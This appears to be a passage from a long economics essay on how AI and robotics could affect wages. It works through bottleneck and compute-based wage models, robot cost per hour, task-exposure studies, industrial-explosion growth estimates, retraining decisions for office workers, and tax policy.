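In the two-input example, suppose all the cognitive workers retrain, so P rises from 1 to 2 while AI keeps C at 100. The physical wage falls only slightly, from 1.96 to 1.92. Output doubles to about 3.92, and the retrained workers earn nearly four times what they did before AI.

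This favorable result depends on AI producing an enormous amount of cognitive work. Physical workers such as plumbers may be worse off with a mediocre AI that replaces office workers than with a brilliant one. Suppose AI is just cheap enough to replace the office workers and produces only as much as they did. C then stays at 1 while P rises to 2, and the physical wage falls from 0.5 to 0.22. Wages in this example depend only on the ratio of C to P, so cognitive output has to double just to keep the physical wage at 0.5.

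Many people could move into physical jobs. Kording and Marinescu measure physical employment by the share of American workers whose jobs require them to use their feet or legs, which is 29.6%. If all other workers joined them, the physical workforce would grow 3.4-fold, and cognitive output would have to grow at least as much to keep wages from falling. Some people would retire or look after their families instead.

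The fixed supply of land and buildings makes the inflow more harmful, because twice as many plumbers can't do twice as much useful work if the number of kitchens stays the same. We can include this limit by replacing P in the formula for output with √(B × P), where B is a fixed amount of land or buildings, set at 1. The owners of B then receive half the income of the physical side of the economy.

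| | Physical wage without a fixed factor | Physical wage with a fixed factor | Owners' income with a fixed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI (C = 1, P = 1) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Abundant AI (C = 100, P = 1) | 1.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Office workers retrain (C = 100, P = 2) | 1.92 | 0.69 | 1.37 |

The inflow now lowers the physical wage by 30% rather than 2%, and the owners' income rises by about 40%. Physical workers still earn more than before AI, and their number would have to grow about 14-fold to erase the whole gain. But the wage is measured in output as a whole, so a plumber whose rent rises faster than other prices gains less than the table shows.

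Kording and Marinescu's own model is more detailed but has the same two forces. AI makes the economy more productive, which raises wages, but it also crowds people into physical work, which lowers them. In their main simulation, the amounts of AI and physical equipment stay fixed while AI takes over more and more cognitive tasks. Wages rise and then fall, so early pay rises would not guarantee later ones. When they let the amount of AI double every six months, wages rise throughout the period of automation and then level off.

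More equipment would also help, because each additional worker would have something to work with. But equipment accumulates slowly. Kording and Marinescu cite figures showing that the capital American businesses use grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, a rate that doubles it in about 21 years.

Under the assumptions of their model, further automation can lower wages only if the share of people in physical jobs rises, which makes that share worth watching. Young people's employment has grown in occupations less exposed to AI, which could be an early sign of such a shift, but not all of these occupations are physical, and employers may be hiring for other reasons.

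### Restrepo's model of an economy run on computing power

The examples so far treat AI as though it simply produced a fixed amount of cognitive work. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what happens to wages when computers can do every kind of work at some cost. For each task, he writes

work done = L + Q/α

L is the human labour spent on the task, Q is the computing power spent on it, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. He calls a task a "bottleneck" if it must expand for the economy to keep growing, unless its value rises without limit. His possible examples include producing food and energy and maintaining infrastructure. Other tasks, such as hospitality and the arts, can stay at the same level without limiting growth.

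As computing power grows, machines eventually do some of every bottleneck task. From then on, a worker's wage can't exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace them. If one unit of computing power adds $2 to output and an hour of a plumber's work takes 30 units to replace, the plumber can earn at most $60 an hour. Further economic growth won't raise the plumber's wage above that limit.

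The labour share, the part of total income that goes to workers, therefore tends towards zero. It can't exceed

H / (Q + H)

where H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers and Q is now the economy's total computing power. Suppose there are ten billion people and replacing each takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, the low end of the range Restrepo uses. H is then 10²⁵. If computers reach 10²⁷, workers receive at most about 1% of income. Restrepo cites a long-run estimate of 10⁵⁴, which would make the labour share practically zero.

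Restrepo doesn't expect workers as a group to become poorer than they were before AI. If they did, some of them could run a separate economy without AI and earn what they used to. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the AI economy competes with them for a fixed supply of land or energy, though he thinks AI would also help to expand that supply.

In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are much less certain that workers will benefit. They point out that AI has already automated some work, so a comparison with a world before any automation is a poor guide to whether workers will gain from here. They also worry that the owners of AI could turn their wealth into political power and pay workers less than their work is worth. I would add that Restrepo's result covers only the sum of all wages, and one group can lose a great deal while the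 total rises.

The hard-robotics future doesn't appear in Restrepo's long-run results, because he assumes that computers can control whatever machines physical work requires. It belongs to the transition, when people whose essential tasks machines can't yet do earn a temporary premium for being scarce. Wages adjust gradually if computing power is the limit, but if the limit is a missing invention, the premium can vanish as soon as somebody invents it. A plumber's work in the hard-robotics future is probably protected by a missing invention, so a plumber could earn good wages for, say, fifteen years and then take a sudden pay cut.

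### Adding a separate cost for physical tasks

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* extends Restrepo's formula by giving physical tasks a much higher α than cognitive ones. In its worked example, replacing an hour of cognitive work takes 10¹⁴ computing operations and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10²¹. People supply 10⁹ hours of work a year. Computing power starts at 10²² operations a year and grows by about 22% annually. Computers can take over a kind of work completely once their total power exceeds α × L, which happens after

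years = ln(αL / 10²²) / 0.2

Setting αL to 10²³ for cognitive work and 10³⁰ for physical work gives about 11.5 years for cognitive work and 92 years for physical work. The labour share is near one half between those dates and falls to zero after the second. If computers can never do some essential physical task, or if computing power stops growing too early, workers keep a share of income permanently.

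The one-half share follows from the example's assumption that output equals √(C × P), which has an elasticity of 1 and always gives each kind of work half the income. If physical work had an exponent of 0.3 instead, its workers would get 30%. With an elasticity of 0.5, physical workers would get nearly all the income.

The dates are just as sensitive to the inputs. The next table changes one input at a time.

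| Change to the example | Cognitive work automated after | Physical work automated after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 years | 92 years |
| Physical tasks need a tenth of the computing power | 11.5 years | 81 years |
| Computing power doubles every year | 3 years | 27 years |
| 160 million workers | 40 years | 121 years |
| Initial computing power is 10²² operations per second | Already automated | 6 years |

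The last two rows matter because the original inputs are odd. The 10⁹ hours equal the work of only about half a million full-time workers. The paper's introduction gives 10²² as the world's computing power per second, but the example uses the same number per year. A year has about 32 million seconds, and correcting this mismatch alone reduces 92 years to six.

The example also keeps α constant, although better algorithms would lower it. Thompson and colleagues report that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. A similar improvement in robot control would bring the physical date forward by about 50 years.

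Other omissions work in the opposite direction. Computing power is the only cost of automation in the example, so hardware problems such as weak robot fingers and worn-out artificial skin don't delay automation. Automation can also be technically possible long before it is worth paying for. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, which found that employing people to do them would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

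### Is it worth retraining for a trade?

For many office workers, physical work would mean a pay cut at today's wages. Manual occupations accounted for 44% of American employment in 2023 but only 30% of earnings, according to Kording and Marinescu's paper. The average manual worker therefore earned about 55% as much as the average worker in other occupations, and would need a raise of about 83% to catch up. Manual occupations include much more than the skilled trades, so this comparison probably makes retraining as an electrician look worse than it is.

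Retraining also takes time. An apprenticeship as an electrician or plumber commonly lasts four years or more, although apprentices earn a wage. Suppose it lasts n years, the apprentice gives up d dollars a year during training, and then earns g dollars a year more than before. The total time needed to break even is

n × (1 + d/g) years

A worker who loses $15,000 a year during a four-year apprenticeship and then gains $10,000 a year breaks even ten years after starting. The hard-robotics future lasts a decade or more by definition, so if it lasts only ten years, this worker gains nothing. A 25-year-old may have another 30 years to benefit if robots stay clumsy, but a 57-year-old who plans to retire at 67 can only break even. But a programmer who has already lost a job and has no similar offer may be better off on an apprentice's wage from the first month.

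Licensing affects how many people can enter a trade. Where the law requires electricians to complete supervised training, qualified electricians have to provide it. If each can supervise one apprentice at a time and training takes four years, the workforce can at most double in four years, however many people apply. This limit protects the pay of people already in the trade and of those who get a place early, but it doesn't help people on the waiting list.

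Demand for a trade is also local. A town that loses most of its office jobs will have more people who want to become plumbers and fewer who can afford a new bathroom. Average wages could rise nationally while the town's plumbers and former office workers both lose out. Moving would help, but it is expensive, particularly if rents are high where there is work.

Workers also have options outside the trades. Kording and Marinescu count surgery, arguing cases in court and classroom teaching as physical work because somebody has to be there. A programmer who likes explaining things might do better to teach mathematics than to learn plumbing, though schools could use AI lessons and hire fewer teachers.

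### Data centres and the demand for electricians

AI creates physical work, because people have to build the data centres and connect them to the grid. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's consumption. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) reports that, in the International Energy Agency's main forecast, their demand will more than double by 2030. In Ireland, data centres' share of national electricity demand rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, and existing contracts could take it to 31% by 2034.

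Growth like this requires substations and transmission lines as well as data centres, so it should create plenty of work for electricians and construction crews. But electricity demand is only an indirect measure of hiring, and it doesn't measure pay. Higher pay for electricians near large building sites would be weak evidence for the bottleneck argument, since any construction boom can cause it. Better evidence would be rising pay for plumbers and electricians in places with no data centres, while office pay there stagnated.

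A data-centre boom can also take work away from other trades. In parts of West London, data centres contributed to a shortage of grid capacity so severe that some housing developers were told in 2022 they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection. The boom may have helped electricians who work on data centres, but probably not plumbers who fit bathrooms in new houses.

Construction work lasts only as long as the investment does. Marciniak compares today's spending with the telecommunications boom of the 1990s. American telecommunications companies raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion by 2002. Someone who started a four-year apprenticeship in installing telecommunications networks in 1998 would have qualified just as the work disappeared. Internet use kept growing after the crash, so correctly predicting that a technology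 will spread doesn't guarantee a worker a job installing it.

The comparison isn't exact, because profitable companies with large cash flows are paying for much of the current construction, whereas many of the telecommunications companies relied on debt. An electrician's skills also transfer to houses, factories and power stations, so a general electrical qualification is safer than training for one kind of data-centre equipment.

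### When AI guides a novice's hands

AI may also reduce the training that physical work requires. A novice could point a phone at the pipes under a sink, and an AI could identify the leak, name the right part and explain each step. The customer would still need someone to do the repair, but that person might not need four years of training.

The effect on pay depends on who uses the guidance. In the bottleneck example with abundant AI and no fixed factor, guidance that lets each existing worker do twice as much raises P to 2 and each worker's pay from 1.96 to 3.84. If the guidance instead doubles the number of workers by bringing in new ones, P also rises to 2 and customers get the same amount of work, but each worker earns only 1.92.

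In a single trade, the newcomers could do more damage than that. Suppose AI guidance doubles the number of people who can replace a tap, and all of them look for work. The price of the job has to fall by 37% before customers buy twice as many if the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, and by 75% if it is 0.5. Some customers will also use the same AI to replace the tap themselves, which reduces demand for both novices and plumbers.

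Wages also depend on which part of the job AI takes over. Thompson and colleagues cite research showing that wages fell when automation took over mainly the most expert tasks in an occupation. If AI writes a plumber's invoices and orders the parts, the plumber has more time for skilled work. But if AI diagnoses the fault, many more people may be able to do the remaining work.

The evidence that AI helps novices the most comes from office work. Marciniak describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which AI assistance raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved most, while the best agents gained little speed and sometimes did slightly worse work. In an experiment with 453 professionals, ChatGPT cut the time needed for writing tasks by 40% and narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger writers.

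Those results may not carry over to plumbing. An AI can give a support agent a complete answer to pass on to the customer. It can also tell a novice plumber to loosen a corroded nut gently, but the novice still has to feel when the nut is about to break. Guidance should therefore help most when the hard part is knowing what to do, as in finding out why a boiler won't start, and least when the hard part is doing it. Mistakes are also more expensive than in customer support, since a novice plumber may flood the flat below.

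Licensing rules will determine how much of this work novices may do. A regulator might let a novice with an AI guide replace a tap but not rewire a fuse box. Experienced electricians would then keep more of their pay than plumbers who earn most of their income from simple repairs, but a laid-off programmer would find it easier to start in plumbing.

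## Work and wages if robotics becomes easy

In the easy-robotics future, a customer with a leaking pipe can hire a robot instead of a plumber, so the robot's hourly cost limits what the plumber can charge. That cost may depend more on how many people it takes to look after robots than on the price of the robots.

### What an hour of robot work costs

Suppose a $20,000 robot works 4,000 hours a year for three years. The purchase price comes to $1.67 an hour. Annual upkeep at a fifth of the price adds $1 an hour, and electricity adds perhaps 8 cents, for a total of $2.75. If the robot works at half human speed, the work a person does in an hour costs $5.50.

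The robot may still need a human supervisor. If a supervisor paid $25 an hour looks after five robots, supervision adds $5 to the cost of each robot-hour, and the human-equivalent hour costs $15.50. Almost two-thirds of that is supervision.

| Change to the example | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| None (one supervisor for five robots) | $15.50 |
| Robots cost half as much | $12.83 |
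| One supervisor watches 20 robots | $8.00 |
| Robots work at full human speed | $7.75 |
| Supervisor works remotely from abroad for $5 an hour | $7.50 |
| No supervision | $5.50 |

Halving the robot's price saves less than $3, but software that lets one person watch 20 robots saves $7.50. Moving the supervisor's job to a poorer country saves $8 and requires no progress in AI. The example leaves out failed attempts, interest and the cost of getting the robot to the customer's house.

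Much shorter payback estimates have circulated in the press. According to the Romanian newspaper Libertatea, Rob Garlick, a former head of innovation research at Citi, told CNBC that a humanoid can already pay for itself in under ten weeks. A $15,000 robot is said to take 3.8 weeks if it replaces a worker earning $41 an hour and 21.6 weeks if the worker earns $7.25. Both figures imply that the robot works about 96 hours a week at full human speed and has no running costs.

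If the robot works at half human speed for 77 hours a week (4,000 a year), needs a fifth of a supervisor's time and has the same rate of upkeep, it recovers its cost in about 13 weeks at the $41 wage. At $7.25 it never does, because it saves $3.63 an hour in wages and costs $5.83 an hour to run. A 13-week payback would still be very attractive, so the most doubtful part of the claim is whether the robot can do the job at all.

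Companies that buy humanoids today seem to wait longer to recover their money. *The World of Humanoids*, by the consultancy Deloitte, puts the robots' productivity at 30–50% of a person's. It estimates that a first fleet of five costs $800,000 to $2 million and pays for itself in six years, while each further robot does so in two. The first fleet costs at least $160,000 per robot, so much of the money probably goes on installation. Morgan Stanley is far more optimistic, estimating that a humanoid costing $5 an hour could match two workers who each earn $25 an hour, according to OODA Loop's *1 humanoid robot at $5/hour can do the work of 2 humans*. The robot might do so by working two shifts, but only if it worked at full human speed with hardly any supervision.

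### Which jobs robots could do

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff (2026), in Anthropic's *What work can robots do?*, rated the physical tasks of American workers by whether robots demonstrated so far could do them. The scale runs from 0, for tasks no robot can do, to 3, for tasks a robot can do in places as unpredictable as a public street. The study covers about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks, and Anthropic's model Claude did some of the rating, according to Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter*.

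El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) reports that physical tasks take up 46% of American working hours and that robots can do 74% of that work, or about a third of all work. For about half of all physical work, though, robots need surroundings built for them, such as an assembly line, so the 74% is consistent with robots struggling to fold a sheet. They can do only about 24% of physical work, or 11% of all working hours, in less controlled places. The 74% is also the combined total for many specialised machines, not for one general-purpose robot.

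Robots are currently cheaper than people for only about 0.3% of work, which El Español describes as a share of tasks and Dagens PS as a share of working time. One example is packing by hand, where a robot costs $45,400 a year and a worker costs $49,000. Automating the work of welders, cleaners and dishwashers costs 3.8 to almost 6 times as much as employing them. Welding is expensive to automate partly because the robot needs other machines to do the rest of the welder's job.

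How long that gap protects workers depends on how fast costs fall. Equipment has historically become about 3% cheaper each year. At that rate, a robot that costs 3.8 times as much as a worker would take 44 years to reach the same cost, if wages stay the same. At 20% a year, it would take six years. The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell much faster than that between 2023 and 2025, but the purchase price is only part of the cost, and cheaper motors won't by themselves make supervision cheaper.

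In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) asked which jobs would be affected if robots gained the abilities that researchers are working towards. They listed 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping and moving over rough ground, and had a language model rate how closely each relates to 52 human abilities, such as manual dexterity. An occupation scores high if it relies mainly on human abilities that are related to many of the robot capabilities. Of the 774 occupations, pile-driver operators score highest and university teachers of foreign languages score lowest.

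They call the measure an upper bound because it ignores cost, regulation and what robots can do now. It is better treated as a ranking, as they also advise, because it doesn't estimate how much of any job a robot could do. Oddly, the method gives spatial orientation, a person's sense of where they are, much more weight than finger dexterity, because more of the 16 capabilities relate to it. This may be why airline pilots rank 14th.

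Both studies put drivers and operators of heavy machinery near the top of their rankings, even though they use very different methods. Their results differ on repair work. Sartor and colleagues give installation and repair jobs a high score, but Legate-Yang and Massenkoff find that robots still can't do many repair tasks because these require dexterity in unpredictable situations. Plumbers therefore have some reason to feel reassured for the next few years, but less if robots become as capable as the easy-robotics future assumes.

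Robots threaten different workers than language models do. Sartor and colleagues find that ranking 22 groups of occupations by exposure to robots almost reverses their ranking by exposure to AI software. About 18% of workers are in industries highly exposed to robotics, compared with 43% for AI. The robotics share is 12% in New York state and 24% in Kentucky. Workers in the jobs most exposed to robots earn $22.88 an hour, while those in unexposed jobs earn $52.97, El Español reports. Workers in the most exposed jobs are also more than twice as likely to be unemployed, so many would have little saved when the robots arrived.

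### Why wages could fall to the robot's cost

The case for a limit on wages has three premises:

1. A robot can do the same work as a person, to a standard the customer accepts.
2. Manufacturers can keep making more robots at about the same cost.
3. Robot owners compete with one another for customers.

If all three hold, nobody can charge much more for a job than it costs to have a robot do it. In the example above, a plumber who wanted $25 for an hour's work would lose customers to a robot that did the same work for $15.50.

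The first robots would not push wages down that far. While robots are scarce, an owner can charge just under the human rate. At nearly $25 per human-equivalent hour, the $20,000 robot brings in about $26,000 a year after upkeep, electricity and supervision. Profits like that lead people to buy more robots, and owners then have to cut prices to keep them busy. Wages therefore depend on how quickly the number of robots grows.

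The fall need not stop at $15.50 either, because that figure includes a supervisor who earns $25. Displaced plumbers could supervise robots, and if enough of them applied, supervisors' pay would fall too. Robots would then become cheaper and the limit on wages would drop again. If everyone ended up earning the same wage w, it would satisfy

w = (2.75 + 0.2w) / 0.5

which gives $9.17. Workers who could find something better elsewhere would leave before wages fell that far, and a minimum wage could also stop the fall, though employers would then use more robots and fewer people.

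This limit applies to work that robots can do, and until they can do nearly everything, automation may raise wages elsewhere. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary of a talk by the economist Anton Korinek, wages probably rise until automation reaches some threshold and then collapse. A small model can reproduce this pattern. Suppose output requires many equally important tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Machines can do a share a of the tasks, one machine does as much as one worker, and there are k machines per worker. As long as people are better paid than machines, the wage is

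w = (k(1 − a) / a)^a

The table uses k = 100 and measures wages relative to an economy without machines.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 70% | 13.9 |
| 90% | 8.7 |
| 99% | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1 |

More machines delay the fall in wages but don't prevent it. With 1,000 machines per worker, the wage when 90% of tasks are automated is 69 instead of 8.7. At 100% it is still 1, because a worker then adds exactly as much as one more machine. Workers would earn no less than they did without machines, but less than a tenth of what they earned at the peak.

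Trammell and Korinek (2023) review a wider range of growth models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. The more easily capital can replace labour, the more likely these models are to produce both explosive growth and a labour share close to zero.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often point out that, because of comparative advantage, people will still have work even if robots are better at everything. People will do the work where their disadvantage is smallest. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that this work will pay well.

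Suppose a robot can fix two taps or pack 40 boxes in an hour, while a person can fix one tap or pack five boxes. The robot is eight times as fast at packing but only twice as fast at fixing taps. If customers pay $1 a box and there are too few robots to pack all the boxes, an hour of robot time is worth $40. Nobody will send a robot to fix a tap for less than $20, so a person can earn up to $20 an hour fixing taps.

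The optimistic version depends on robots staying scarce. Suppose instead that anyone can add robots at a cost of $6 an hour. Owners compete until the price of robot time falls to $6 an hour, so a robot can fix a tap for $3. The person still has a comparative advantage in fixing taps and would earn even less packing boxes, but their wage falls from $20 to $3.

Two ordinary economic arguments conflict when applied to a capable robot, which is both a worker and a manufactured product. The first is that an economy can usually absorb more workers without wages collapsing, since there is always more that people would like done. The second is that competition drives the price of a manufactured product down towards its production cost. If robot services stayed expensive, manufacturers would build more robots until the price fell. An endless supply of useful work for robots would delay this fall,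 but it would also encourage manufacturers to build them faster. Human wages can stay high over the long run only if there is valuable work that robots can't do, or if something stops manufacturers from making enough robots.

### Human service, land and energy

People may keep some valuable work because customers want a human to do it. In an editorial in Infobae, The Economist questions whether a robot orchestra would be worth having and hopes that people could trade "relational" services, such as musical performance, for robot-made goods. Customers probably care less about having a human plumber than a human musician, since most mainly want the plumbing fixed.

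This work could support everyone only if the people doing it keep receiving money from outside their group. Musicians and barbers can pay each other, but they also buy food and electricity from companies that own robots. Unless the owners of those companies also spend money on human services, the musicians and barbers will run out of money.

If everyone spends a share s of their income on human services, and these services are the only source of wages, the labour share equals s. Korinek told the Clearer Thinking podcast that about two-thirds of output now goes to labour. If s is 10%, output has to grow to 6.7 times its present level for total wages to match today's. With tenfold growth, total wages would be about 50% higher than now, although labour's share of output would be far smaller. Total wages therefore need not fall, but that depends on rapid growth and on rich people wanting human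 company.

Robots also can't make land, and the editorial warns that rent could become most of measured economic output. Suppose a worker spends 35% of their income on rent, and their wage falls from $25 to $15.50 while the price of everything except rent halves. They can then afford 8% less of what they used to buy. If rent doubles as well, they can afford 40% less. A worker who owns a home would do much better than one who rents.

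Scarce energy would make robots more expensive, which should help the people who compete with them, but only slightly. If electricity cost ten times as much, the robot in the example would cost an extra $1.44 per human-equivalent hour, so a full-time worker could charge about $2,900 more a year. But a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, and now pays 16 cents for each, would pay $14,400 more for electricity.

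Scarce capital helps workers more, at least temporarily. If investors could earn 60% a year by building factories, they would expect a similar return from robots. For a robot whose value averages $10,000 over its life, that return would add about $3 to the cost of each human-equivalent hour of work. Rapid growth could therefore hold wages up, but this effect would fade once investment opportunities became less profitable.

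### Robots that build robots

Manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, so even perfect robot control software would not change wages immediately. In the example, one robot works 4,000 hours a year at half a person's speed, so it replaces one full-time worker. Replacing all the workers in a trade of half a million people would take half a million robots, or about 30 years of production at the 2025 rate.

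Production could accelerate if robots worked in the factories and mines that supply robot makers. *The Industrial Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, and Forethought thinks this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and finally very small machines build things from the bottom up. The first stage could be very good for plumbers and builders because it increases demand for their work before robots can do it. In the second stage, the stock of robots might double about once a year. Its most recent doubling took six years, according to *The Industrial Explosion*.

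*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates the speed of growth in more detail. It uses American data on what 398 industries buy from one another and how much equipment each needs, then assumes that robots and computers replace all workers while production methods stay the same. If a dollar's worth of factories, mines and machines can produce 59 cents' worth of new ones each year after replacing what wears out, and all of that output is reinvested, the economy doubles in ln 2 / 0.59, or about 1.2 years. The doubling times below are calculated from the paper's growth rates, and each row adds one more restriction.

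| What the estimate includes | Doubling time with current operating hours | Doubling time with round-the-clock operation |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Poorer mines and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

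The price of robots has little effect on the doubling time in this calculation. Even if robots and the computing that replaces human thinking both cost ten times as much as assumed, an economy with current operating hours and none of the later restrictions doubles in 2.1 years. Making steel, machinery, buildings and power stations takes up most of the doubling time. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also concludes from American industry data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

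Today's economy has far too many shops and too few machine-tool factories to start growing at that rate. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore models the transition, using energy output as a rough measure of the economy's size. With half of income saved and a half-year construction delay, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. The number of robots passes 20 million around year four and reaches hundreds of millions by year eight if factories run day and night. On that path, robots could become plentiful in a single trade long before the whole economy had doubled.

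These estimates start from the point when robots can do all the work, including the last few percent, such as difficult repairs. The model also assumes that a planner directs all investment towards growth, and it leaves out planning permission, lawsuits and strikes. It gives good reason to think that limits on factories and materials alone wouldn't hold growth down to today's few percent a year, but it doesn't show whether full automation will happen.

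Materials could still slow growth considerably. According to part 1, building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to solar power and batteries cuts the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45 a year, before allowing for construction delays. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take a year or two.

Part 2 compares its robot numbers with an Epoch AI estimate that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids in 2030 if demand surged. To grow from 16,000 in 2025 to even 5 million in 2030, annual production would have to double 8.3 times, or about once every seven months. Part 2 also mentions doubling times of 10 to 16 months for established kinds of robot. At those rates, production would reach 5 million a year between about 2032 and 2036.

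*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, because AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. Better technology would lift some of the limits in the growth models, which hold production methods constant. But institutions don't automatically speed up too. During the pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on a Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, perhaps partly because they had to announce such meetings 15 days in advance. A government that takes two years to approve a power station is unlikely to do it in two months without an unusual reason.

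### Forecasts for homes and workplaces

The Economist's November 2026 editorial predicts that robots will arrive first in homes, with the first million in America in 5 to 15 years, and spread to factories, hospitals and building sites over the following years and decades. A million robots would reach less than 1% of American households. They would also do a lot of work that is now unpaid, such as loading the dishwasher. They could free up a great deal of time, particularly for women, with little effect on wages outside domestic service.

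According to the same editorial, political resistance could slow robots but probably won't stop them. Reluctant local authorities and opposition from taxi drivers, injury lawyers and others are already slowing the spread of self-driving cars. Robots threaten many more occupations, so they may meet stronger resistance. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) includes regulation and production bottlenecks among nine arguments against very rapid growth. Regulation seems the more serious obstacle for plumbing robots, since a city can ban them from working on gas pipes however many are built.

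Garlick's forecasts are bolder. A 2024 Citi report that he led predicts 1.3 billion AI robots by 2035 and over 4 billion by 2050. But BB.LV's *Replacing humans with robots can already pay off in just 10 weeks* (2026) says the 2035 figure includes self-driving vehicles and various service robots, so it could be right even if very few of the robots are humanoids.

Sceptics mostly dispute when the robots will arrive and what shape they will take. The Fortune commentary *Specialized robots not humanoid robots will dominate robotics* predicts that humanoids will become much cheaper and better over the next decade and advises companies to buy specialised machines until then. Brooks expects the first profitable humanoids with any dexterity to take more than a decade. Specialised machines could still lower the wages of packers and drivers in the meantime, so workers can't assume their jobs are secure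 just because humanoids are clumsy.

Robots may also change where work takes place. Companies have tended to move factories to countries with low wages, but cheap land and energy will matter more if robots do the work. A worker who earns $3 an hour is still cheaper than the robot in the example, but may be laid off anyway if the factory loses its export orders to automated factories in America. The Economist suspects that voters will object less to robots that take foreigners' jobs than to robots that take their own, and that governments may become less welcoming to migrants once machines can pick fruit and lay bricks.

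### Who owns the robots

A plumber could respond by buying a robot. While robots are scarce, one that costs $20,000 and earns $26,000 a year would be an excellent investment. Once they are plentiful, competition reduces the owner's profit to an ordinary return. At 5% on the robot's average value of $10,000, that is $500 a year. To replace a $50,000 wage at the same rate, the plumber would need $1 million in capital.

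Timing matters because high returns compound. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of two equally large countries whose capital can grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first produces twice as much as the second after two years. In the same way, someone who starts with savings and can afford to reinvest the returns would quickly move ahead of someone who lives from one wage to the next, as many of the workers most exposed to robots do.

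Ownership of the software could matter even more than ownership of the machines. If one company controlled the only AI that could mend pipes, it could charge robot owners so much that a robot repair cost barely less than a plumber's. Plumbers' wages would fall less than under competition, but the company would collect most of the gains. If many suppliers competed, plumbers would face the full drop in prices, and customers would get cheap repairs, though people with no income still couldn't afford them.

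Governments would have to raise money differently. A 25% tax on wages raises about 17% of output when workers receive two-thirds of output, but only 2.5% when they receive a tenth. Korinek observes in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that the whole tax system is based on the assumption that people earn income from work.

The state could tax income from all sources and pay everyone an equal amount. In a country with an average income of $90,000, a 20% tax would pay everyone $18,000 a year. If output tripled, the same tax would pay $54,000, so rapid growth makes a generous payment much easier to afford. A tax on land could raise part of the money without driving production abroad, because land can't be moved. The state could also give people shares in robot companies or own some of the companies through a public fund, which would pay out even if parliament later cut benefits.

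Taxing robots would protect wages more directly. In the example, a tax of $1 per robot-hour adds $2 to the cost of each human-equivalent hour, so plumbers could charge $2 more. Customers would pay for that protection, and a robot that would save homeowners money might not get built. Bill Gates has suggested reserving some jobs for people, which would have a similar effect. Such a rule would keep plumbers employed at $25 an hour when a robot could do the work for $15.50, costing customers an extra $9.50 an hour. A direct payment could support the plumber's income without making anyone do unnecessary work, although some plumbers would prefer to keep the job.

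It may be hard to agree on any of this after the robots arrive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people have to arrange some kinds of power-sharing before AI progress accelerates, because those who come out ahead will have less reason to agree later. Workers also lose bargaining power if robots can do their work, since a strike then costs an employer little.

The problem is harder in countries that own few robots. America could tax a robot factory in Texas and pay Americans from the proceeds, but a country that lost its clothing exports to that factory couldn't tax it. People in that country would benefit from cheaper goods only if they had something else to sell or if richer countries chose to share the income.

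## What programming skill is worth in each future

AI automates software work in all three futures, so programmers can't avoid that automation by correctly predicting how robotics will develop. Progress in robotics directly changes the value of only some of what they know.

Suppose a programmer builds a booking system for a plumbing firm. The job includes deciding what to build as well as writing the code, since the firm may ask for a faster calendar when its real problem is that plumbers keep driving back for parts. If an AI writes the program, someone has to judge and repair it. Noticing that it has booked a boiler replacement into a one-hour slot, for example, takes knowledge of plumbing. If the firm also wants a sensor that shuts off the water when a pipe leaks, someone has to make the software work with a real valve, which may stick.

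### Which parts people will still pay for

| Part of the skill | If robotics stays hard | If robotics becomes easy |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Deciding what to build | Valuable while customers can't say exactly what they need | Much the same |
| Judging and repairing AI's work | Valuable until AI makes few costly mistakes | The same, but that point may come sooner |
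| Knowing a field of application | Valuable, especially if the knowledge comes from physical work | Less valuable once robots gather the same knowledge |
| Making software work with equipment | Valuable, but for a small number of people | Valuable during installation, then much less |

Writing code is worth little on its own because AI already does it cheaply. When OpenAI announced GPT-4, Mostly Python's *Yes, you should still learn to code* conceded that people who have learned some of a programming language's syntax but can't solve problems with it may already write less useful code than an AI tool does. This concession is more credible because the author wrote a popular programming textbook and admits to a bias in favour of learning to code.

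The value of judging AI's work depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a program has a 10% chance of containing a fault that would cost $50,000, and a good engineer finds 60% of such faults. Checking the program is then worth $3,000. If better AI cuts the chance of a fault to 0.5%, the same check is worth $150.

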